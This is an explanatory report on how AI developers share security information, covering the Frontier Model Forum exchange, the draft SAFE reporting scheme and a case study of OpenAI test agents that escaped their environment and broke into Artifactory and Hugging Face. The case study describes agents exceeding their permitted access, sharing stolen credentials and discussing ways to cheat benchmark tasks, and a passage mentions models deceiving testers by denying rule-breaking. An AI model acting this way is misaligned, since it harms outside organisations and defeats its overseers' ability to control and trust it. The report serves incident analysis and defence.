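The Forum has had a mandate to build an exchange since its launch in July 2023. It started by making sure that researchers at the other companies heard about material that members had already published, such as Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Meanwhile the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year defining what companies could share and arranging legal protections.

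The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from).
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who is behind an attempt and what signs it leaves.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, cyberattacks or autonomous action.

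The first two categories are mostly attack knowledge, in the first section's terms. The third is closer to research knowledge, because a competitor can learn from it what a model can do. The 2025 announcement described the agreement as covering "capability advances".

Five controls limit what can go wrong:

| Control | Risk it addresses | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Only six members | A careless or hostile recipient leaks the report | Other developers don't get the warning |
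| Three categories | Members trade business secrets, or bury useful warnings in trivia | Capability reports still reveal research progress |
| Nine permitted uses | A rival uses the report to build a stronger model | The sender can't see what the rival does with it |
| Intellectual-property terms | The sender loses rights over a technique it has described | The recipient can't forget the idea |
| Antitrust terms | Authorities treat the exchange as collusion | The line between safety and business plans is unclear |

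A report goes to at most five other companies, which keeps the risk of a leak low. But other developers may have the same flaw and never hear of it. Alibaba isn't a member of the Frontier Model Forum, though its Qwen model was the easiest to attack in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. The Forum intends to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, according to its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

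The Frontier Model Forum also defends the narrow scope on practical grounds, arguing that a vague mandate leads companies to share too much low-value information and not enough with the people who need it. With three defined categories, the Forum can bring together the teams that work on each problem.

### Nine permitted uses

The agreement allows companies to use shared information only for listed purposes. The first two columns below show the uses the agreement sets, and the third is an estimate of how far each use could also help a company build a better model.

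| Permitted use | What the recipient may do | Possible help with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Profile attackers and recognise their activity | Very little |
| Safe development of models | Create training data to close known safety gaps | The same data may improve the model in other ways |
| Incident response | Prepare for particular attacks | Very little |
| Model evaluations | Write safety tests and run red-team exercises | A test of a dangerous skill can show how to bring it out |
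| Safeguards | Defend against known attack methods | A more precise filter also refuses fewer harmless requests |
| Safety research | Study safety and enable independent evaluations | Some safety techniques make models more useful |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and procedures | Very little |
| Monitoring and detection | Spot misuse, break-ins and odd behaviour | Records of an agent's mistakes help to correct them |
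| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair flaws in its own systems | Very little |

Eight of the nine descriptions contain a limiting phrase, such as "for safety and security purposes only". The ninth, safety research, has no limit beyond its subject. It is also the hardest use to separate from ordinary AI research, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably is useful for almost everything.

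### Noticing a breach

Suppose one member reports that its model rarely finds security flaws when asked directly, but finds many when it has certain tools and must check its own work. A second member's safety team tries the same set-up on its own model, which the agreement permits as an evaluation. The model does surprisingly well, and the team adds a safeguard. A month later, colleagues who build a coding product hear about the result and adopt the set-up for customers. Only this last step breaks the agreement, and it happens entirely inside the second member's company.

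The first member sees a rival's product improve and can't tell whether the improvement came from its report, a published paper or the rival's own work. This is harder to investigate than the 2012 leak from Microsoft's early-warning programme, because the shared material never appears in public.

A sender could plant distinctive text in the shared files to check whether a rival trains on them. If the rival's public model can later complete that text, the rival has probably trained on the files. But the agreement allows members to create training data from shared information to fix safety gaps, so training on the files is not necessarily a breach. The check would work better if senders could mark some files for testing only, because any sign of training on those files would then be suspicious.

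The recipient is better able to prevent misuse. It could restrict shared reports to named safety staff, record each use, and let an outside auditor inspect the records. The Forum's public descriptions of the agreement mention no audits, penalties or grounds for expulsion, though the agreement itself may contain some.

Members can also informally punish a company they distrust by no longer sending it useful reports. This threat probably has some effect in a group of six that deal with each other repeatedly, but withholding reports also does damage when the suspicion is wrong. A company that can't verify how its rivals use a report may leave out the details, and outsiders wouldn't know that the exchange had become less useful. Capability reports are the most likely to be affected, since they help rivals the most.

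### Antitrust limits

Competition law makes companies cautious about sharing plans with rivals, because doing so can help the companies coordinate instead of competing. Lawyers have warned that coordination among the leading AI developers could count as restricting output under US law, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government consider an exemption for safety work, but OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, thought this unnecessary.

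The warning arose in a debate about slowing AI development, which is much closer to restricting output than exchanging jailbreaks is. A jailbreak report reveals nothing about prices and little about future products. A report on a dangerous capability in an unreleased model is more sensitive, because a rival that learns of a problem likely to take months to fix can guess that the launch will be late and adjust its plans. The Forum could reduce this risk by having neutral staff remove dates and product names before other members see a report. It says its legal and technical systems ensure antitrust compliance but does not explain how.

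Small companies have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI developer Cohere, argued that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. The same three companies reportedly also plan a standards authority modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Gomez's objection also applies to the Forum's exchange. If only members get early warning of attacks, their products will be safer partly because they are members.

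### What the members have shared

In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped their efforts to make models safer. The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity prompts that could be used for either legitimate or harmful work. In May it said that the shared information had led to concrete improvements across member firms.

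Outsiders can't easily check any of this because the Forum hasn't published how many reports members sent, how many flaws turned out to affect more than one company, or how long repairs took. It could publish all three figures without helping an attacker much. The figures would also show whether all six members contribute, which matters because a company could sign the agreement and read the other members' reports without sending any of its own.

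The mention of jailbreak collections suggests that several companies now hold copies of the same sensitive archive. Each has to protect it as carefully as the company that compiled it. In tests described in the previous section, 0DIN found that old jailbreaks gradually stop working on newer models. Members could therefore reduce the danger by deleting entries that no longer work on any model still in use.

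In 2026 the exchange expanded to cover distillation, in which a developer copies a stronger model by training a cheaper one on its answers. Members can help each other detect this by describing the accounts and patterns of questions that revealed earlier copying. Such descriptions fit the Forum's threat category reasonably well, but the harm is partly commercial. A company that reports a suspected copier is protecting its lead over competitors as well as helping to prevent a copy that might lack its safeguards, so this part of the exchange needs closer antitrust scrutiny than the sharing of jailbreaks.

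The Forum has also taken up the severity scale for jailbreaks mentioned in the previous section. It published a draft in November 2026 and is taking comments until 21 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The draft focuses on cyberattacks and gives a jailbreak four scores from zero to three. Two are for how easy it is to deploy and to discover, and the other two concern capability:

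- Capability gain is zero if the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing better than existing tools, and three if the model performs about as well as one with no safeguards.
- Capability scope is zero if the jailbreak works for a single action or target, and three if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack.

A company could use the scores to tell others how urgent a problem is without sending them the prompts. Companies could also use them to decide when to relax restrictions on old material. The scale compares each jailbreak with the tools available at the time, so one that scores three for capability gain today may score zero in two years if ordinary tools can do the same by then. That would give the Forum a clearer test for releasing material than Microsoft's promise to declassify the Paraphrase Project data once the risk subsides. For now, the Forum advises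 against relying on the draft.

### SAFE

On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* invited comments on a draft from the Open Secure AI Alliance. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft. The alliance then had more than 120 member organisations, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

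The alliance wants AI developers, companies that use AI agents, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Government agencies could join as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are not members, Cybersecurity Dive reports, although the proposal followed incidents in which their models escaped test environments and broke into other companies' systems.

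Members would report three kinds of event:

- an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation
- it breaches confidential information
- it keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised

Members would also have to report certain near misses. They would have to report an event even if the AI system, or the people running it, believed the target was a simulation. Otherwise, a developer could avoid reporting almost any accident during testing by calling it an honest mistake.

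Near misses may be the most valuable information to share. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that nobody publishes accounts of agents that tested a boundary and failed, although other organisations running similar agents need to know about them.

The draft sets a series of deadlines:

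| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | The member tells affected organisations |
| 72 hours | It tells customers about any credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | It sends SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | It publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | It provides an update on the remedy |

Developers are currently much slower to disclose incidents. The security company Manifold Security examined 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

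How much the deadlines would help depends on when they start to run. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, by email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. A deadline that ran from discovery would have brought the notice forward by about one to six weeks, but could not have made OpenAI find the breach sooner.

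### Publishing before the remedy

In ordinary software, an advisory usually appears with the patch. Under SAFE, a public report could come up to 60 days before the member explains its remedy. An attacker could use that time to try the same approach on other agents.

The first section's formula gives a rough estimate of when publication is worthwhile. Publication raises p, the chance that an attacker obtains the detail, to 1. With the invented figures for the version without a proof of concept, the expected harm is then $300,000 a week, or about $2.6 million over 60 days. Each organisation that can act on the report gains $240,000, so the benefit exceeds the expected harm if at least eleven can act on it. An alliance of more than 120 could plausibly include that many, though organisations would gain less from a report that doesn't yet include a remedy to copy.

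The draft makes the 30-day deadline subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. This is sensible when a flaw is still unfixed, but it also lets a company that wants to stay silent use any of these constraints as an excuse. Letting SAFE's staff decide whether a delay is justified would be safer, since they would already have the confidential report.

SAFE's own publications also carry some risk. The Linux Foundation suggests that SAFE might release reusable tests and detection rules. A test that reliably makes an agent misbehave is close to a proof of concept, and a detection rule reveals what defenders look for. Reference configurations, which show how to set up an agent safely, reveal much less to attackers.

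### Prompts, logs and credentials in one place

After an incident, members would have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's steps, the tools it called, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. This evidence is more dangerous than most failure analyses. The logs may contain private data that the agent took, so each extra copy exposes the victim again. Identities and permissions show which accounts are worth stealing, and a thief could use any passwords, access keys or other credentials that still work to get into a system.

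A member could preserve the raw evidence but send SAFE only a summary, so SAFE would hold far less of value to a thief. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, envisions broader access. He told Axios that the software around an agent resembles an aircraft's flight recorder, and that experts with access to the recordings could choose better safeguards.

Manifold's collection has roughly four incidents a month over about 15 months. If SAFE's members reported every one and each took 90 days to fix, a thief who broke in at any time might find about 12 unresolved incidents on file. That is close to the number in Mozilla's bug tracker when an intruder read about ten severe flaws that were still open. Near misses would add to the total, perhaps many times over, since most never become public.

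Credentials are the easiest part to make safe. The victim can cancel them as soon as it learns of the incident, and the report can describe the kind of access they gave without including them. To check whether the same credential appeared in two incidents, members can compare hashes, which are codes computed from the credentials. A hash doesn't reveal the original if the credential is long and random. Prompts are harder because an investigator often has to run them. SAFE could send experts to examine them on the member's own computers, much as IBBIS could test screening software without handing over the dangerous sequences.

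The Linux Foundation's Akrites project lets only the assigned case team open a new report. SAFE could adopt the same precaution and delete raw evidence after the remedy. But deletion could make it harder to find failures that recur across incidents, which SAFE is meant to do, because an old log may contain a pattern that nobody was looking for when it arrived.

### Missing legal protection

SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and others report safety problems in confidence. NASA runs the system, but a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has the power to punish. NASA removes the reporter's identity, and the FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within ten days, as TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026) explains.

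SAFE has none of these arrangements yet. Reports would go to the alliance itself, according to TinyFish, a company that sells tools for AI agents. Removing identities is only a design principle so far. The draft also offers no legal safe harbour to companies that disclose embarrassing incidents. A second article from TinyFish, *flight recorders without immunity*, predicts that companies will respond rationally to these incentives, which presumably means reporting as little as they can. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been little pushback and companies wanted to share. Companies that support a voluntary proposal have not yet had to report a serious failure of their own, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that they will share.

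Immunity modeled on the aviation system would help mainly with near misses. The aviation system doesn't protect people who report accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and many of SAFE's reportable events are equivalent to accidents because an agent has already entered someone's system or exposed their data.

Anonymity would also protect developers less than it protects pilots. Only a handful of companies could have been training the most capable models in a given month, far fewer than the thousands of pilots who might have made a particular mistake. Details of the agent's tools or writing style could narrow the list further. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats anonymity, enforcement and the choice of who receives reports as separate decisions. SAFE could therefore appoint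 an independent custodian even if it can't offer immunity, which only governments can grant.

### Where SAFE stands

Early outside reactions were mostly favourable. Krell supported the proposal, as did Jeremiah Fowler of Black Hills Information Security. Fowler thought more evidence from real incidents would help defenders recognise new attacks and avoid duplicating work. TinyFish made the most detailed criticism.

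In September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a current request for comments. The software company GitLab joined the alliance in October, but GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) didn't mention SAFE. The alliance had not announced a final version by early December, so the deadlines and duties above remain proposals.

| | Forum agreement | SAFE proposal |
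|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since March 2025 | Draft |
| Reach | Six large developers | Developers, users of agents, cloud providers and others |
| Reason to send a report | The sender chooses to | A listed event has occurred |
| Who sees the details | Other members | SAFE's staff, and experts it consults |
| What the public learns | General updates and some guidance | Preliminary reports and recommended safeguards |
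| Largest exposure | A rival misuses research knowledge | A thief steals the central archive |

SAFE would reach the businesses that run agents, which can often act faster than a model's developer by removing an agent's permissions. The Forum reaches the people who can retrain the model, and a serious flaw may require both responses. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, SAFE would depend on victims and customers to report many failures of the most widely used models.

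SAFE's size would be a serious problem only if every member received full reports. At the leak rates estimated for Microsoft's programme, the chance of at least one leak a year among 120 recipients would be between 7% and 25%. Under the draft, confidential reports go to the exchange and everyone else receives lessons. This avoids most of the 120 copies but makes the exchange's own security much more important.

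### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic considered testing each other's models for problems that the developer had missed, which would avoid exchanging reports about their own failures. They had already tried a version of this in 2025. According to Mint, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with dangerous requests.

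According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, which summarises the original report, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement in 2026. It would have let each company query the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, and each would have promised not to keep the other's data.

This arrangement has a clear advantage over the Forum's use restriction because the model's owner knows exactly what the tester received. The owner runs the model on its own computers and can log every question and answer. It could also spot distillation, which would normally need far more answers than a safety test. But the owner still couldn't check whether the tester had deleted its copies, and the testers would still remember which attacks worked. Deletion also makes it harder for the tester to confirm later that a fix has worked, unless the owner supplies the old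 prompts from its logs.

Excluding unreleased models lowers both the risk and the benefit. Any paying customer can already query a commercial model, so a rival would learn little it couldn't find out otherwise. But the owner would hear about problems only after the public had started using the model.

News reports disagree about what happened next. Mint described the companies as still negotiating in September 2026. The headline of the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, uses the past tense, and the report's summary places the talks before that year's security incidents. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, though this comes second-hand from a podcast. Neither company has announced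 a signed agreement since, so Ehsan's account is more likely.

Ehsan suggests two obstacles, distillation and legal liability. If a rival warns a company about a danger and the company releases the model anyway, the warning could become evidence against it in court. Elon Musk, who proposed a similar scheme, said the liability "would be enormous". Musk meant this as a reason for companies to take such warnings seriously, but a cautious lawyer could advise against inviting them. The Forum raises the same concern, because a member that is told about a jailbreak and doesn't fix it can't later claim it didn't know.

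OpenAI has since turned to testers that don't sell competing models. In November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, they can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, far more than Anthropic would have seen. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of testers but noted that they get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Using independent testers reduces the danger of helping a competitor, but it also means Anthropic's staff don't learn directly about flaws that their own models might share, as they would have through cross-testing.

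## The Hugging Face intrusion: one incident, three public accounts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. The test measured how well the models could attack software, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An unreleased research model caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, contributed. The agents obtained credentials, some private data and four private code repositories.

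Hugging Face, OpenAI and a small team of outside investigators each published a long account of the same failure. Comparing them shows what each party was willing to disclose and when.

### The private report to JFrog

OpenAI made the first disclosure, to the software company JFrog, before the Hugging Face break-in. JFrog makes Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran on its own servers and that its agents used to install software packages. In late June, agents took control of Artifactory, and on 4 July they overloaded it. OpenAI's engineers found the intrusion the next day. On 6 July, after blocking the flaw behind it on their own copy, they reported the flaw to JFrog, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The tests resumed on 7 July.

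This was quick by the usual standards of coordinated disclosure, but it didn't prevent the break-in, because the agents then used a different, previously unknown Artifactory flaw. In *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), JFrog praises OpenAI for running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, though such a system can still have unreported flaws.

JFrog could also fix only part of the problem. The agents had attacked a shared service because it was blocking them from a better test score, and other developers' agents might do the same. OpenAI has a policy for reporting flaws it finds in other companies' software, including software it uses internally. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange was an obvious channel for reporting the agents' behaviour, since it covers autonomous action, but OpenAI mentions only JFrog in its account of its early July response.

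OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the agents had been doing. A security alert on 27 June had led staff to the same test, and the on-call team had advised that it could continue. A sharing agreement would not have helped much at that stage, because the people who could have warned others did not know a warning was needed.

### Two companies investigating one break-in

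Hugging Face announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, that it had fixed the flaws the agent had used, and that it had told law enforcement. The company did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to further agent activity on its own systems. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own intruder, and had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned from this exchange that its models were the attackers.

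Comparing a few identifiers in private settled within a day what the public notice had left unresolved for four days. The notice, published on 16 July, contained no server addresses or account names that OpenAI could have checked against its records. Leaving them out was reasonable, because the attacker might have been a criminal group that would have covered its tracks after seeing them. But Hugging Face could have sent each address to its owner at little risk. It's unclear when Hugging Face found OpenAI's address, so the company may not have been able to do this sooner.

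Hugging Face's investigators first gave the attack logs to commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on their own computers, so the attack data and the credentials in it never left the company. A company may not think of sending raw logs to an AI provider for analysis as sharing, but it creates another copy of the most sensitive material.

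On 21 July, a day after linking its models to the intrusion, OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted that they were responsible. The post gave few details, and within days prominent people in the field were asking for more. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted far more information so that others could learn from the incident. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at a rival company, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know how the main agent had justified its behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, posted 13 points to explore.

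Those three mainly wanted to know why the models had behaved as they did. That information helps prevent a repeat and is of fairly little use to an outside attacker. The security company Penligent also listed exploit details among the things OpenAI had not disclosed, though it mentioned write-ups that come after a fix. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report after its review, but gave no date.

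### The state of the repairs

| Date in 2026 | Disclosure | Repairs at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI privately reports an Artifactory flaw to JFrog | OpenAI has blocked that flaw on its own copy |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | Hugging Face has closed its entry flaws, but the Artifactory flaw that let the agents out is still open |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility and does not name Artifactory | JFrog is working on a patch |
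| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline, and JFrog announces its fix | JFrog has protected its cloud customers and told the rest to upgrade |
| 28 July | OpenAI names Artifactory | No change |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives a talk at Black Hat, a security conference | The fix has been out for at least nine days |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | The fix has been out for at least 30 days |

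Hugging Face published its technical details 11 days after announcing it had closed the flaws involved, and its timeline still referred to Artifactory only as a package proxy. OpenAI named Artifactory a day after JFrog announced the fix. OpenAI didn't say it had waited for the fix, but the order of events suggests it did.

The omission gave only partial protection between 21 and 27 July, because OpenAI's first post described the software as a cache for package registries and disclosed that it had a serious unpatched flaw. A knowledgeable attacker could have drawn up a short list of products and searched each one for the flaw. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, and AI models that can find flaws unaided make it worse. OpenAI could have described the software more vaguely for another week without making the post much less useful.

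After 27 July the danger shifted to customers who run Artifactory on their own servers, because they had to install the update themselves. The release notes credited OpenAI's staff with finding eight flaws (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*). Customers needed this information to know that the update mattered, but it also showed attackers that comparing the old and new versions would be worthwhile. Judging by the experiments on Firefox and Windows patches, an attacker with a strong model might need only hours for that comparison.

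JFrog wrote that a company that takes weeks to act on a reported flaw helps attackers. Its own announcement came three weeks after OpenAI's first report. JFrog may have fixed the flaw in that report earlier, since the announcement covers several flaws and doesn't date each fix.

### Three accounts of the same events

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Outside investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Security teams and its own users | AI developers and the public | Researchers studying how AI models behave |
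| Technical detail | The attack on its own systems, step by step | The whole sequence from May to July, with causes and planned remedies | The agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration |
| Code | Specific lines of code and evidence from its systems | None | Not the subject |
| Transcripts | None from OpenAI; it rebuilt the agents' actions from logs | Reviewed internally, not reproduced | About 1,300 examined, short excerpts published |
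| Main omissions | The name of the package software | The prompt, code and most of the agents' actual messages | Events after 13 July, and how the safeguards failed |

Hugging Face's account is the most detailed on the attack, although the company had no access to the models or OpenAI's records. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it recovered about 17,600 actions from logs on an outside machine the agents had used, and matched them with its own logs. A victim can therefore publish a full technical account without the cooperation of whoever caused the incident, provided the attacker leaves its logs behind.

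*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's 37-page report as notably less technical than Hugging Face's. OpenAI's report leaves out the code, but it identifies the components that failed, the type of each flaw and the order in which the agents combined them. With those details, an attacker needs the code less than it seems. In the earlier case of the Cambridge computer scientist, an AI agent wrote an exploit in under a minute from a much vaguer description. Waiting for the repairs probably protected people more than leaving out the code did.

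Some of OpenAI's omissions are hard to justify on security grounds. Its staff had shown real messages between the agents in a talk at Black Hat, and the video was online. OpenAI's report, published three weeks later, quotes little more than a one-line request for a missing file and adds a hypothetical example. Anyone planning an attack could watch the talk, so leaving the messages out of the report mainly inconveniences researchers who want the evidence in one document.

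The missing prompt is a bigger loss, because another developer could use the exact wording to check whether its own models misbehave under the same instructions. Forlini notes that the test, a public benchmark called ExploitGym, comes with standard prompts that companies can customise. If OpenAI used a standard prompt, it could have said so in one sentence. Forlini also notes that OpenAI did not respond to a question about the omission.

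Those writing the reports also had to decide whether to name other companies affected by the incident. The agents had used a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. After news reports that the agents had accessed Modal's systems, Hugging Face amended its report to say that Modal itself had not been hacked. OpenAI called another affected company "Organization 1", and the outside investigators left out search terms that would have revealed services not yet publicly linked to the incident. Other developers lose little from this anonymity, since they can learn how an outside account was misused without knowing whose it was.

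### The terms of the outside investigation

The third account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt, who had publicly pressed OpenAI for answers in July, took part under a contract with METR. Greenblatt's inclusion suggests that OpenAI did not want only friendly reviewers.

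The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The original plan was for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data. They began with about 285 transcripts and ended with about 1,300, which included the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

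OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, posted under the same title, lists subjects that were out of scope, including the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not check its claims. They also could not query the research model responsible for most of the activity, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either.

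OpenAI and the investigators agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, and that OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't already public. The private version of the report contained more than a hundred verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They marked the paraphrases and stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

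The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate.

### Who controlled the findings

OpenAI chose the period and the questions, could remove text, and could decline to invite the same people next time. Critics argued that a company with this much control can't call the result independent. Some wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour. The terms METR accepted at OpenAI excluded much of what such an investigation would examine.

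Defenders of the restrictions can point to trade secrets and security, but OpenAI itself gave a reason for only some of them.

| Restriction | Reason OpenAI stated | Reason observers inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty verbatim excerpts | Intellectual property | Hiding research secrets |
| Details of the main model's training removed | Intellectual property | Hiding research secrets |
| No access to the main model | None, except that it had locked the model away after the incident | Hiding research secrets |
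| Nothing after 13 July | None given | Avoiding scrutiny of later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems |
| Right to redact non-public information | None given | Controlling what the public learns |

The suspicion about the later break-ins is only partly convincing. The limit didn't keep them secret, since OpenAI described them in its own report and at Black Hat, and disclosed that agents had gained administrator control of a group of its machines. But because of the limit, the public has only OpenAI's account of how serious the break-ins were.

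Intellectual property is a more plausible reason, and it concerns what the first section called research knowledge. For example, OpenAI had the investigators replace part of one agent's self-chosen name with "[big]". According to Greenblatt's summary, this agent had a larger budget than another agent with the same task, so the missing part may have revealed the size of the budget. Rivals could use that figure to estimate how much computing power OpenAI puts into its tests.

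A limit of thirty excerpts is still a crude way to protect such secrets, because the risk depends on what the excerpts contain, and a single one can reveal a training method. OpenAI could have checked each excerpt for sensitive content and released the harmless ones in full. Paraphrases preserve the general meaning, but researchers who want to judge a model's intentions often need its exact words.

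Locking the model away could also have been a sensible precaution, given what it had done. But OpenAI could have run it on an isolated machine and let the investigators submit questions through its staff. The investigators could then have tested whether the model would behave the same way under slightly different instructions. If OpenAI's concern was instead secrecy, it could have reviewed the answers before releasing them.

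The best evidence for the critics comes from the investigators themselves. Wijk and colleagues disclose that they knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but marking every redaction can't show readers where they chose to soften a sentence. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

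### Lessons for defenders and attackers

OpenAI's most useful finding for other developers may also be among the safest to publish, because attackers learn almost nothing from it. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones the agents discussed with one another while looking for ways to cheat. Developers can respond by removing impossible tasks from their tests or by watching agents more closely when they get stuck.

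Other details help both sides:

| Published detail | Use to another developer | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Many tests shared one package server and one set of credentials | Separating its own tests | Knowing what to look for inside an AI company |
| Staff saw an early alert and let the test continue | Setting firmer rules for stopping tests | Estimating how long an intruder can go unnoticed |
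| The agents' commands and code | Writing detection rules | Adapting them to similar systems |
| OpenAI's planned defences | Copying them | Planning a way around them |

OpenAI also tested a possible remedy. It gave the models the instructions and software that customers get, and in preliminary experiments this reduced the models' tendency to break into other systems during the test by a factor of more than 100. Other developers could easily try this. However, OpenAI measured the effect with a test it created after the incident, and developers often remove these protections on purpose to see what a model can do.

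There is some evidence that defenders used the published detail. The security company Elastic matched each stage in Hugging Face's account with rules in the products it sells and told customers which rules to switch on. Elastic says the rules already existed, so the account helped it check its coverage more than build anything new. JFrog drew the broader lesson that companies should assume agents will find and use any resource they can reach.

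However, the incident also suggests that sharing written attack methods is risky. JFrog reports that the full chain of events took three million hours of computing on AI chips, which would cost about $6 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Once one agent had found a way into Hugging Face's systems, agents in separate tests reproduced it, and they shared the credentials they obtained. Copying the method cost far less than finding it. This is a strong reason to keep such details private until the flaws are fixed. It is weaker evidence of danger after that, because the agents were copying an attack on flaws that were still open.

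On 19 July the agents also downloaded a public exploit for a recently disclosed Linux flaw, adapted it and used it to take control of one of OpenAI's own machines. The exploit worked because OpenAI hadn't yet updated that machine. This is a documented case of a public proof of concept helping an attacker.

Neither the three accounts nor the news coverage of them mentions an attack that used what the accounts disclosed. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who borrowed an idea from Hugging Face's timeline would be hard to identify, and VulnCheck's figures show that the first evidence of an attack often appears more than a year after a flaw becomes public.

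### The wiki incident and the promised deadlines

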